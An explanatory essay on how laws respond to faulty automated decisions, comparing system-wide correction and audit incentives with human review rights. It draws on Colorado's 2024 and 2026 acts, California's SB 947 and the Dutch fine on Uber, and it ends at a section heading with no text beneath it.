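# When automated decisions fail: legal incentives to correct and monitor the system or to return to human decisions

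## Two legal responses to an automated decision that goes wrong

An automated decision is one about a person or case that software makes, or that its output materially shapes. Public bodies use such decisions to award benefits and to advise judges on release from jail. Companies use them to sort job applicants, grant loans and approve medical care. The body that uses the system is its operator, which some laws call the "deployer" or "controller". The law has two broad ways to respond when these systems make mistakes. It can push operators to find and remove the fault for everyone, or it can require a person to take over the decision or check it. Most current laws do some of both.

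Suppose Ruth, who works in a school kitchen, applies to a public agency for rent assistance, which is available to tenants who earn less than a set amount each month. In December her employer pays early because of the holidays, so she receives two months' wages in one calendar month. The agency's software adds them together, places her above the limit and rejects her application.

Ruth appeals. A caseworker reads her payslips, sees what happened, reverses the refusal and pays the arrears within a few weeks. But the software still adds up wages the same way. The refusals sent to her colleagues in the kitchen stand unless they appeal too, and the same thing will happen next December.

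Suppose instead that the agency asks why the refusal happened. It learns that the program sorts wages by the date they arrive, when it should sort them by the month they were earned. Programmers change that rule, staff search the old files for refusals with two paydays in one month, and the agency reopens the 400 it finds. System-level correction means changing the data, rule or model so that the same error stops for everyone. Searching the old files is a separate step, which an operator can skip even after fixing the program. System-level correction is slow, while Ruth's rent is due now, and a botched correction would affect as many people as the original fault did.

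Something similar to Ruth's case happened in Michigan in 2025 to Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare disease. She qualified for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, through a programme for disabled adults who work. The state's computer system had no record of her disability and put her earnings above the limit, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. The state reversed the refusal after months of pushback, and Noon told Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *'I just wanted to give up'*, that she had come close to quitting several times. The lawyer who helped her has seen other wrongful refusals, and correcting Noon's file did not fix those.

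Most people do not get as far as Noon did. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers health plans sold on the US government's insurance website, where insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks. Patients appealed roughly 263,000 of these denials, well under 1%, and insurers upheld 66% of those they reviewed. These figures include denials by people as well as by software, and some of the denials were surely correct, but they still show how few of an operator's decisions an appeal system reviews. Appeals also catch errors unevenly. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that money and education will probably determine who appeals, and that some people who do will persuade a human reviewer to decide wrongly in their favour.

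### How the software fails

Ruth's agency used a program with fixed rules, which people wrote and the program applied the same way every time. Such a program fails when someone has written a wrong rule. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses the food-aid case *Barry v. Lyon* as a point of comparison. In that case, an automated data match imposed an eligibility requirement that federal law did not contain, and the fix was to remove the match.

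A correctly written rule can also become wrong later. Until 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel a job seeker's income support after persistent failures to meet work-search duties without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then made this decision discretionary, so officials had to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody updated the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people lost their payments this way and that quality checks at both agencies involved missed the problem.

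Unlike a fixed rule, a statistical model finds patterns in past cases and gives each new case a score, such as a 20% chance that the applicant is not entitled. It has no single condition that a programmer can strike out. Wrong data causes errors in both rules and models, but a model can also be trained to predict the wrong thing. If Ruth's agency wanted to predict fraud, it might train a model on past accusations of fraud, because that is what its files record. The model could then predict accusations very well and reproduce the habits of the investigators who made them. A model trained when most tenants had steady monthly wages will also become less accurate once many of them work irregular shifts, even if the program is unchanged.

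Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can process a regulation and an applicant's letter as ordinary prose. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested eight of them on 225 scenarios with exceptions inside other exceptions, a common pattern in benefit and immigration rules, and found systematic errors. The paper also presents a rule engine that competes with such models, and the models it tested date from April 2026 or earlier, so it is better evidence of the type of error than of how often the newest models make it. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank households for aid and found that two runs of the same model could put the same households in a markedly different order. The models' choices became fairly consistent once they received risk scores from a conventional statistical model. A system with such unstable rankings might refuse Ruth one day and approve her the next, leaving her caseworker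 with no rule to correct.

### Counting the errors

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, does not show who is affected by the mistakes. In the invented figures below, two systems each decide the same 1,000 applications, 800 of them from people entitled to the benefit.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled, approved | 720 | 780 |
| Entitled, refused (false negative) | 80 | 20 |
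| Not entitled, refused | 180 | 120 |
| Not entitled, approved (false positive) | 20 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 900 |

Both systems are 90% accurate, but system A turns away four times as many people who qualify, while system B pays four times as many who do not, some of whom may later be told to repay the money. Here a "positive" is a finding of entitlement, so Ruth is a false negative. In a fraud detector, a positive is an accusation, so an innocent person who is accused is a false positive. In the table, system A issues 260 refusals, 80 of them wrong. If applicants appealed as rarely as the patients in KFF's data, there would be fewer than three appeals, although someone who has lost rent money may well be more willing to appeal than someone with a medical bill.

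A system that produces scores can also be tested for calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequency. If 500 applicants each get a 20% chance of being ineligible, about 100 of them should turn out to be ineligible. A score can pass this test overall and fail it for a particular group. Suppose half of the 500 work irregular shifts, and 25 of those 250 are ineligible, compared with 75 of the other 250. The total is 100, but the true rate is 10% for shift workers and 30% for everyone else, so the score makes shift workers look twice as risky as they are. Even with a calibrated score, the operator still has to choose the cutoff between approval and refusal, and moving it reduces either false positives or false negatives while increasing the other.

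Validation means testing, before or during use, whether a system's outputs match what they are meant to measure or predict. Ruth's agency could have compared a few hundred of the software's results with careful decisions by experienced caseworkers, but the comparison would have caught the payday fault only if the sample included a December. This is a reason for monitoring, which means continuing to measure errors and effects once the system is running.

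*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined a process in which software produced the decision, the award and the letter to the survivor. A disability lawyer quoted in WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) summed up the result as errors in 8,000 of 8,100 cases. These cannot all be read as wrongful refusals, because VA OIG's recommendations concern the notification letters as well as the decisions, and at least one family received $22,692 in error, as Task & Purpose reported. VA OIG told the benefits agency to monitor the automation and to revise its quality checklist so that automated decisions would get the same scrutiny as claims processed by staff.

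### Four kinds of human involvement

Calls for "a human in the loop" can mean at least four arrangements, and each would have done something different for Ruth.

A ban stops software from making the decision in the first place. The European Union has one for platform work, the driving and delivery jobs that people get through apps. The National Law Review summarises the directive as requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. Under a similar ban on benefit refusals, no program could have refused Ruth by itself, but a caseworker who relied on the same wage total still might have.

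Human review before a decision leaves the software in place and puts a person between its output and the applicant. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what makes this review meaningful in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must understand the system and its limits, weigh the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Spot checks do not qualify, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

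The usual worry about this arrangement is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, overlooking problems that the system failed to flag and following advice that is wrong. Ruth's caseworker might see "income above limit" on the screen and never open the payslips. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that people cannot provide the oversight such policies require. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree that humans often review algorithms badly, but they don't think this justifies leaving the decision to the machine, which in their view relies too heavily on what is easy to quantify. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, found no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores.

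Under human review on request, the software's decision takes effect and the person can then ask someone to look at it again. UK law now relies on this arrangement. On 5 February 2026 it went from generally prohibiting significant, wholly automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The operator must tell people about the decision, hear their side, let them contest it and provide a human reviewer if they ask, normally within a month. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) adds that operators should track the results of these reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the software. Ruth might not benefit from these safeguards, because the ICO also says that a program which merely applies a simple rule set by a human is not making a decision of its own, and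 an income limit looks much like such a rule.

Human fallback returns a whole class of decisions from the software to people, usually after something has gone wrong. Australia's response to its unlawful cancellations comes close to this. In July 2024 the head of the employment department paused the cancellations, which protected job seekers but did not replace the cancellations with human decisions. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, by the department's present secretary, Simon Duggan, sets out a staged restart, with compensation for people harmed and, for the provisions due back in early 2027, human involvement wherever the law calls for discretion. This combines correction with human fallback, because the system's fault was the lack of human judgment and correcting it meant adding a person.

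Returning to human decisions also requires enough staff. Missouri required food-aid applicants to complete a telephone interview, but its call centre was so congested that nearly half of all refusals were procedural, mostly because the interview had not been completed. The agency had 200 to 300 staff for all its calls and related tasks, and estimated that it needed more than 400 to answer calls alone. A federal judge ruled that the failures violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Daw and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors and that fairness depends on managing the whole operation. The Missouri case suggests that this also applies to operations run by people.

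### Compared with what?

The same three questions apply to each of the following cases: which human decisions are the automated decisions being compared with, what is the error rate, and who had reason to look for the errors?

US food aid illustrates how much a system's apparent performance depends on the baseline. Federal reviewers sample cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits. Caseworkers and data systems both contribute to these decisions. In fiscal 2023, the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The figure was 44.5% when late notices, unclear letters and faulty procedure were also counted. System A in the table, where 31% of refusals are wrong, does worse than the 17%, and system B, at 14%, does slightly better. Both would look good against the 44.5%, but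 only because that figure includes other kinds of mistake. The broader rate also varied by state in fiscal 2024, from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025).

Without a shared baseline, arguments about automation tend to stay unresolved. VA officials say automated tools have made claims decisions faster and more accurate, GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports. Employees of the same department told Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, that one such tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Both may be right, but neither account shows how staff alone would have handled the same claims. Staff make costly errors too. According to FedScoop's *VA OIG*, the inspector general traced over $67,000 in wrongful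 payments and medical costs to a dozen cases in which staff improperly overrode the claims software.

Ruth knows about her own refusal but cannot see the other 400. Her agency has all the files, but a wrongful refusal has no consequences for it until somebody complains. Official measurements can further weaken an agency's reason to look for wrongful refusals. In June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture promised consequences for states over a food-aid payment error rate of 10.62%, above the 6% threshold (USDA 2026). That rate covers only households that received benefits, so a state can lower it without finding any family it wrongly turned away. A private company that tests its own system may produce evidence for a lawsuit against itself, so liability rules can strengthen or weaken its reason to look for errors.

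## Colorado's two laws: from a duty to find bias to a right to human review

Colorado's legislature has tried both approaches. In 2024 it passed an act that required operators to look for discrimination in their systems. In May 2026 it repealed that act before it took effect and replaced it with one based on notices, data correction and human review. State Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both acts.

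### The 2024 Act

The first act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Ruth's refusal would probably have fallen outside the act, because a program that adds up wages by a fixed rule hardly fits its definition of AI and an early payday in December is not a protected trait.

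Operators had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. They had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data and performance measures, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and the monitoring planned after launch. Operators also had to carry out a separate yearly review to check that the system was not causing discrimination. If an operator did all this, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Some operators with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from most of the paperwork.

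An operator that discovered discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general, who could also demand to see its assessments. The act exempted the assessments, but not the notice, from open-records requests.

A duty to report one's own faults gives an operator a reason not to find any. The act tried to offset this with a cure defence, which shielded an operator from liability for a fault that it found and fixed itself. The operator had to discover the violation through internal review, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or feedback it had invited. It also had to otherwise follow a recognised risk framework, and it bore the burden of proof. The defence worked only against the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. An operator could not have used it against an applicant who sued under older discrimination law. The act did not define "cure",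 so an operator could not be sure whether it had to reopen old refusals or only repair the model.

This design already included individual rights. Operators had to tell people about the system before the decision and give the main reasons for any adverse decision. People could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

### The 2026 Act

Senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May after final votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 Act had passed by narrower margins, 28–7 in the Senate and 41–22 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

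The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the term "high-risk artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology", which covers most software that processes personal data and produces an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The act applies when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

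| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning the system's faults | Reasonable care against discrimination | None in the act; older discrimination law still applies |
| Duty to look for faults | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment, yearly review | None |
| Duty to report faults | Notice to the attorney general within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Records | Assessments, kept for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, kept for three years after each decision |
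| Correction of data | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Cure | Defence for violations the operator finds and fixes | 60 days to fix a violation after official notice, until 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

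The law firm Davis Polk lists the risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care among the most controversial elements that the new act omits. The change is more mixed for individuals. The 2026 Act covers simple programs that the 2024 Act would not have covered and, unlike the 2024 Act, defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors. They must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. However, the 2026 Act's "commercially reasonable" standard allows an operator to refuse a review because of its cost, which the 2024 Act's "technically feasible" standard did not.

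If Colorado's act applied to Ruth's agency, a reviewer would have to look at her payslips and would very likely reverse the refusal. Her right to correct data would not help, because her employer reported the right wages on the right dates and the software misused them. The exemption for scores and predictions means that the right to correct data does not cover errors made by statistical models either. A tenant can have a false eviction removed from their file, but if the file is accurate and the score is misleading, they can only ask for a review. The exemption has a rationale, since a prediction about the future is not a fact that somebody can look up and amend.

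Under the 2024 Act's cure provision, the operator had to find the fault itself. Under the 2026 Act, the attorney general finds the violation, sends the operator a notice if a cure seems possible, and may sue only if the operator has not fixed it after 60 days. Operators that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this cure period. The act itself does not prohibit wrong decisions, so a violation now means a missing notice or an unavailable review. An operator could therefore cure a violation by sending the missing notices while still using the faulty model. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods the office offered and how many operators failed to cure in time.

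Enforcement will start small. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Why the first act never took effect

Polis signed the 2024 Act "with reservations" and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Technology companies and other businesses objected to its costs and the breadth of its duties, and in August 2025 lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to challenge the Act, and the replacement bill appeared within weeks. The timing suggests that the suit added pressure, although Polis and the business lobby had wanted changes for two years.

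xAI's suit has continued since the repeal of the law it challenged, but it is unclear how much of the case survives. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended because of the suit. State officials and lawyers have continued to prepare for 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still treated that date as settled on 20 November.

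The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same day, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. His office published a first draft on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore some of what individuals lost when the legislature replaced the first act. Refused applicants would receive the specific reasons for the outcome, any inference the system drew about them and any score. In one example, a landlord who demands a larger deposit must disclose that the tenant scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, and which data produced that score. The law firm Seyfarth writes that the draft would also require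 human review to be staffed and documented, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

Business and privacy groups both want changes to the interim draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months between publication and compliance. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. None of these changes would restore the duty to search for faults, which only the legislature could do.

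### What an operator gains by not looking

An invented example shows why an operator may prefer not to know about flaws in its system. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions and wrongly refuses 400 applicants, costing them $2,000 each, or $800,000 in total. One flaw in the model causes 300 of these refusals. An audit would find the flaw, and the audit and repair together would cost $200,000. Repairing the flaw before the next 10,000 decisions would save applicants $600,000, so the audit and repair are worth doing.

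The lender's own costs are different. Suppose the lender faces a $2 million penalty if someone proves that the flaw broke the law. If the lender never looks for the flaw, the chance of proof is 5%. Once an audit report is on file, lawyers and regulators can demand it, and the chance rises to 30%. Repairing the model does not undo past refusals, so this risk remains.

| The lender's choice | Audit and repair | Expected penalty | Total |
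|---|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Looks, without legal protection | $200,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| Looks, with a complete cure defence | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Without protection, the lender saves $700,000 by not auditing. It would audit only if the chance of proof without an audit were above 40%. A larger penalty gives it even more reason not to audit here. At $4 million, not auditing costs $200,000 and auditing costs $1.4 million, because the audit multiplies the expected penalty.

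A complete cure defence removes most of the problem, but looking still costs the lender $200,000 for the audit and repair, against an expected $100,000 for not looking. The lender will look only if the chance of proof without an audit exceeds 10%, since 10% of $2 million is $200,000. A larger penalty does help in this case. With a 5% chance of proof, any penalty above $4 million is enough. A cure defence therefore depends on outside enforcement, because without it an operator has little liability to avoid. The defence also has to be reliable. If it removes only half of the lender's exposure, because applicants can still sue under other laws, looking costs $500,000 and the threshold rises to 25%.

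The 2024 Act went further than a cure defence because it required operators to look for bias. The attorney general can prove with one letter that an operator has no impact assessment, but may need years to prove that a model discriminates. If the attorney general asked one lender in ten for its assessment, and a complete cure defence were available, a penalty of more than $1 million for having none would make it cheaper for lenders to look for bias than not to. However, an operator can satisfy such a duty with an assessment designed to find nothing, a problem that also arises with New York City's audits of hiring software.

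Operators can have other reasons to audit their systems. A lender loses profit when it refuses good customers. With a complete cure defence, a gain of about $334 from each of the 300 corrected refusals would make the audit pay for itself. An agency like Ruth's has no such gain, because each wrongful refusal saves it money.

Human review on request, the main remedy in the 2026 Act, corrects few of these errors. If 10% of the 400 wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, a person reviews 40 cases. If half of those succeed, the lender corrects 20 decisions, which account for $40,000 of the $800,000 in losses. The repair would prevent 300 wrong refusals. Reviews would match that only if every wrongly refused applicant asked for one and three in four succeeded. The assumed 10% is far higher than the appeal rate in KFF's insurance data, which is well under 1%.

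The two remedies work well together. After the repair, 100 wrong refusals remain. If the rates stay the same, reviews would correct five of them. Those five applicants may have unusual circumstances that no practical change to the model would account for.

### Existing rules that reward looking

In 1996, Congress added a self-testing privilege to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It lets a lender test its own compliance and keep the results from regulators and from applicants who sue. If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the privilege holds only if the lender takes appropriate corrective action. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to identify the likely cause, assess the extent of the problem and provide relief to applicants whom the test identifies as probable victims, with some exceptions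 such as expired claims. These steps go further than Colorado's undefined "cure" required and are closer to searching the old files in Ruth's case.

The privilege, however, covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people who pose as borrowers to a branch and comparing how staff treat them. The official commentary on Regulation B excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files because it relies on information that already exists. Such analysis is the most obvious way to audit a scoring model. A lender that feeds invented applicants into its model might have a better claim to the privilege, since those results do not come from its files.

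A privilege is also a weaker incentive than a cure defence, because it hides the test results but leaves the lender liable if somebody proves the violation by other means. In the example above, it would lower the chance of proof from 30% back to 5%. A lender that tested would then expect to pay $300,000, which is $200,000 for the audit and repair plus the same $100,000 in expected penalties it would face without testing. Raising the 5% would not encourage testing, because the expected penalty would grow equally whether or not the lender tested. The privilege removes the penalty for testing but adds no reward, so the lender needs some other motive, such as avoiding new violations next year.

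Texas has a defence that resembles Colorado's abandoned one. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant is not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from others. The defence also covers violations found through internal review if the defendant substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. It does not list repair as a condition, but the attorney general must give the defendant 60 days to cure the violation before suing.

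Operators need the Texas defence less than they would have needed it in Colorado. The Texas act prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent. Most faults that an audit would uncover are accidents of data or design, so they would not violate the act. The defence gives operators little incentive to look for these faults, since the penalty it waives would rarely have applied. An operator that finds an unequal effect may still have to worry about federal discrimination law, where the defence does not help.

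### Who pays when people trust the system too much

So far the example has treated the lender as a single decision-maker. In practice a developer often builds the model, a lender buys it, and an employee decides whether to accept its output. Each could prevent some errors. John Prather Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) set out the standard model for situations in which two parties can each spend money to make an accident less likely. If one party always pays for the harm, the other has no financial reason to be careful. A negligence rule, under which a party pays if it took less than reasonable care, can give both a reason to be careful.

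That result assumes that both parties understand the risk. Suppose a lender can check each output for $10, the model is wrong in 4% of cases, each error causes $2,000 of harm, and a check catches half of the errors. Checking is then worth an average of $40 per case, four times its cost. But if the lender believes the error rate is only 0.4%, it values a check at $4 and does not check, even if it must pay for all the harm. It would have to owe $5,000 per error, two and a half times the harm, before checking seemed worthwhile. If it split the liability equally with the developer, a check would seem worth only $2.

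Michael Spence studied a similar problem in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). Buyers who underestimate how often a product fails will not pay enough for a safer one, so the market provides too little safety. Making the producer liable gives the decision to a party better placed to know the failure rate. By the same reasoning, developers of decision software should bear more of the liability when their customers tend to over-trust it. But if developers bear too much, customers have no reason to check the software. Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose a compromise in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Under their rule, operators pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and manufacturers pay for accidents where nobody was negligent, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep improving the machine.

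These models are theoretical and don't measure how lenders or caseworkers behave, and two of the three predate the technology by decades. But they help interpret a little-noticed part of the act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide liability between developer and operator according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for, and a contract cannot shift the cost of one party's own discriminatory acts to the other. A developer therefore cannot sell a flawed hiring tool and leave the employer to pay for everything. The act also requires developers to disclose known limitations, which addresses over-trust more directly than moving liability does. But the liability rules apply only to discrimination, so they give developers no new reason to fix errors that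 affect everyone equally.

### California: a person must confirm the dismissal

California's Senate Bill 947 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, as CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not rely on it.

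This avoids the main weakness of review on request, because the employee does not have to ask. Every dismissal that rests mainly on software should get a check before it takes effect. But the wording steers the reviewer toward evidence that supports the software's recommendation, and a thick personnel file is likely to contain some. Automation bias also inclines the reviewer to accept the recommendation. A reviewer who rejects an output protects only that employee, and the law's published summaries do not mention any duty to find out whether the same software misjudged others.

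The legislature softened the bill before passing it. An earlier draft let employees obtain a copy of the last twelve months of data about them and sue for damages, while the final law gives them a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The bill was also a narrower version of one from 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill because it would have required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Labour unions sponsored the new law and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

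The civil penalty is $500 per violation. At the 5% chance of proof used above, the expected penalty for skipping a check would be $25, less than the cost of an hour of a manager's time. The Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which may worry employers more.

The California privacy agency's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, but only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with Colorado's law, which also covers software that only guides or assists a human decision. An employer in Colorado therefore cannot avoid the law by adding a competent reviewer if the software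 still influences the outcome.

Businesses that remain covered must generally let people opt out of the automated decision and use another process, unless they offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. An opt-out would create a small human fallback, because some cases would bypass the software entirely. An appeal will usually be cheaper, because only people who received an unfavorable decision have a reason to use it, so many businesses will probably choose it.

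Another exemption covers employers and schools that use software solely to assess applicants' ability to perform. They do not have to offer an opt-out if the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination, so an operator that wants to rely on the exemption has a reason to validate its system. This is one of the few provisions in either state's new law under which evidence about the whole system relieves an operator of a duty to individuals. Its value will depend on how much proof the agency demands, since an employer could otherwise just assert that its software works.

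### When an operator's own audits cannot be trusted

The incentive calculation assumed that an audit finds the flaw and that the lender then repairs it. Neither is certain when the operator chooses the auditor, the data and the questions. The 2024 Act left impact assessments to operators or contractors they hired, kept the results from the public and gave one office the power to enforce the Act. A lender with a thorough-looking assessment would also have gained the presumption of reasonable care. Applicants would have had to trust a process they could not see, run by a company with money at stake.

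Individual rights can expose faults even when the operator is unwilling to look for them. Ruth knows what she earned, and a reviewer who reads her payslips can discover a fault that the agency never thought to test for. Notices can also help people bring claims under older laws. A tenant who learns which score and data led to a larger deposit can show them to a lawyer, and tenants who compare their letters may notice a pattern that the landlord has missed or ignored. Review can also restore a person's job or benefit before an audit has begun.

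In the example, reviews on request correct 20 wrongful refusals, while an audit that leads to a repair prevents 300. As a rough estimate, reviews would do more than audits if fewer than one audit in 15 led to a repair. If half of the wrongly refused applicants asked for a review, instead of a tenth, reviews would correct 100 refusals, and one audit in three would have to lead to a repair to match them. Better notices and easier appeals can therefore change which approach does more good, especially where operators treat audits as paperwork.

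Reviews can also lead to a repair. The flaw caused three-quarters of the wrong refusals, so about 15 of the 20 successful reviews should involve it. An employee who read those 15 files together might well see what they had in common. The 2026 Act requires developers to give operators instructions for monitoring the system, and the Colorado Department of Law's August draft suggests that these include ways to analyse results in aggregate. The Act does not require operators to do this analysis, or to change the model when the same reversal recurs.

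## Uber's fine and the European ban on decisions made only by machine

Colorado's new act lets software make decisions and offers people a review afterwards. But the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, generally forbids significant decisions made by software alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking that rule and for telling its drivers too little about the software.

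### The case against Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation. Before the 2026 decision, the authority had fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending personal data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

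The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, summarizes the latest decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected fraud included needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

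Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber also says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. However, Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that Uber says it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through software alone, which suggests that it once did.

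Uber was in breach because of what the CNIL calls the "complete absence of human intervention", and because of the missing information. The EDPB's summary contains no estimate of how many suspensions were mistaken. When the authority announced the fine, neither it nor Uber had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. An error rate would not have changed the main finding, because suspending a driver without human intervention broke the rule whether the driver had cheated or had only driven around roadworks.

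*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%, and that the authority did not divide it between the two findings. Uber calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure, which would put the fine at about €6.5 million per driver, leaves out other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation have to seek it separately. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action for them.

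A rule that doesn't depend on accuracy is easier for the regulator to enforce. The regulator only had to establish how Uber's process worked to prove that nobody took part in the decisions. Proving that the software suspended too many honest drivers would have meant working out, years later and mostly from Uber's own records, who had cheated. The rule also protects people before they lose anything. A driver who can explain a detour to a reviewer before being suspended keeps that week's income, whereas even a successful appeal comes after the driver has gone without it. But if a person must review every suspension first, a driver who is cheating passengers can continue until someone reads the file.

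### How Article 22 works

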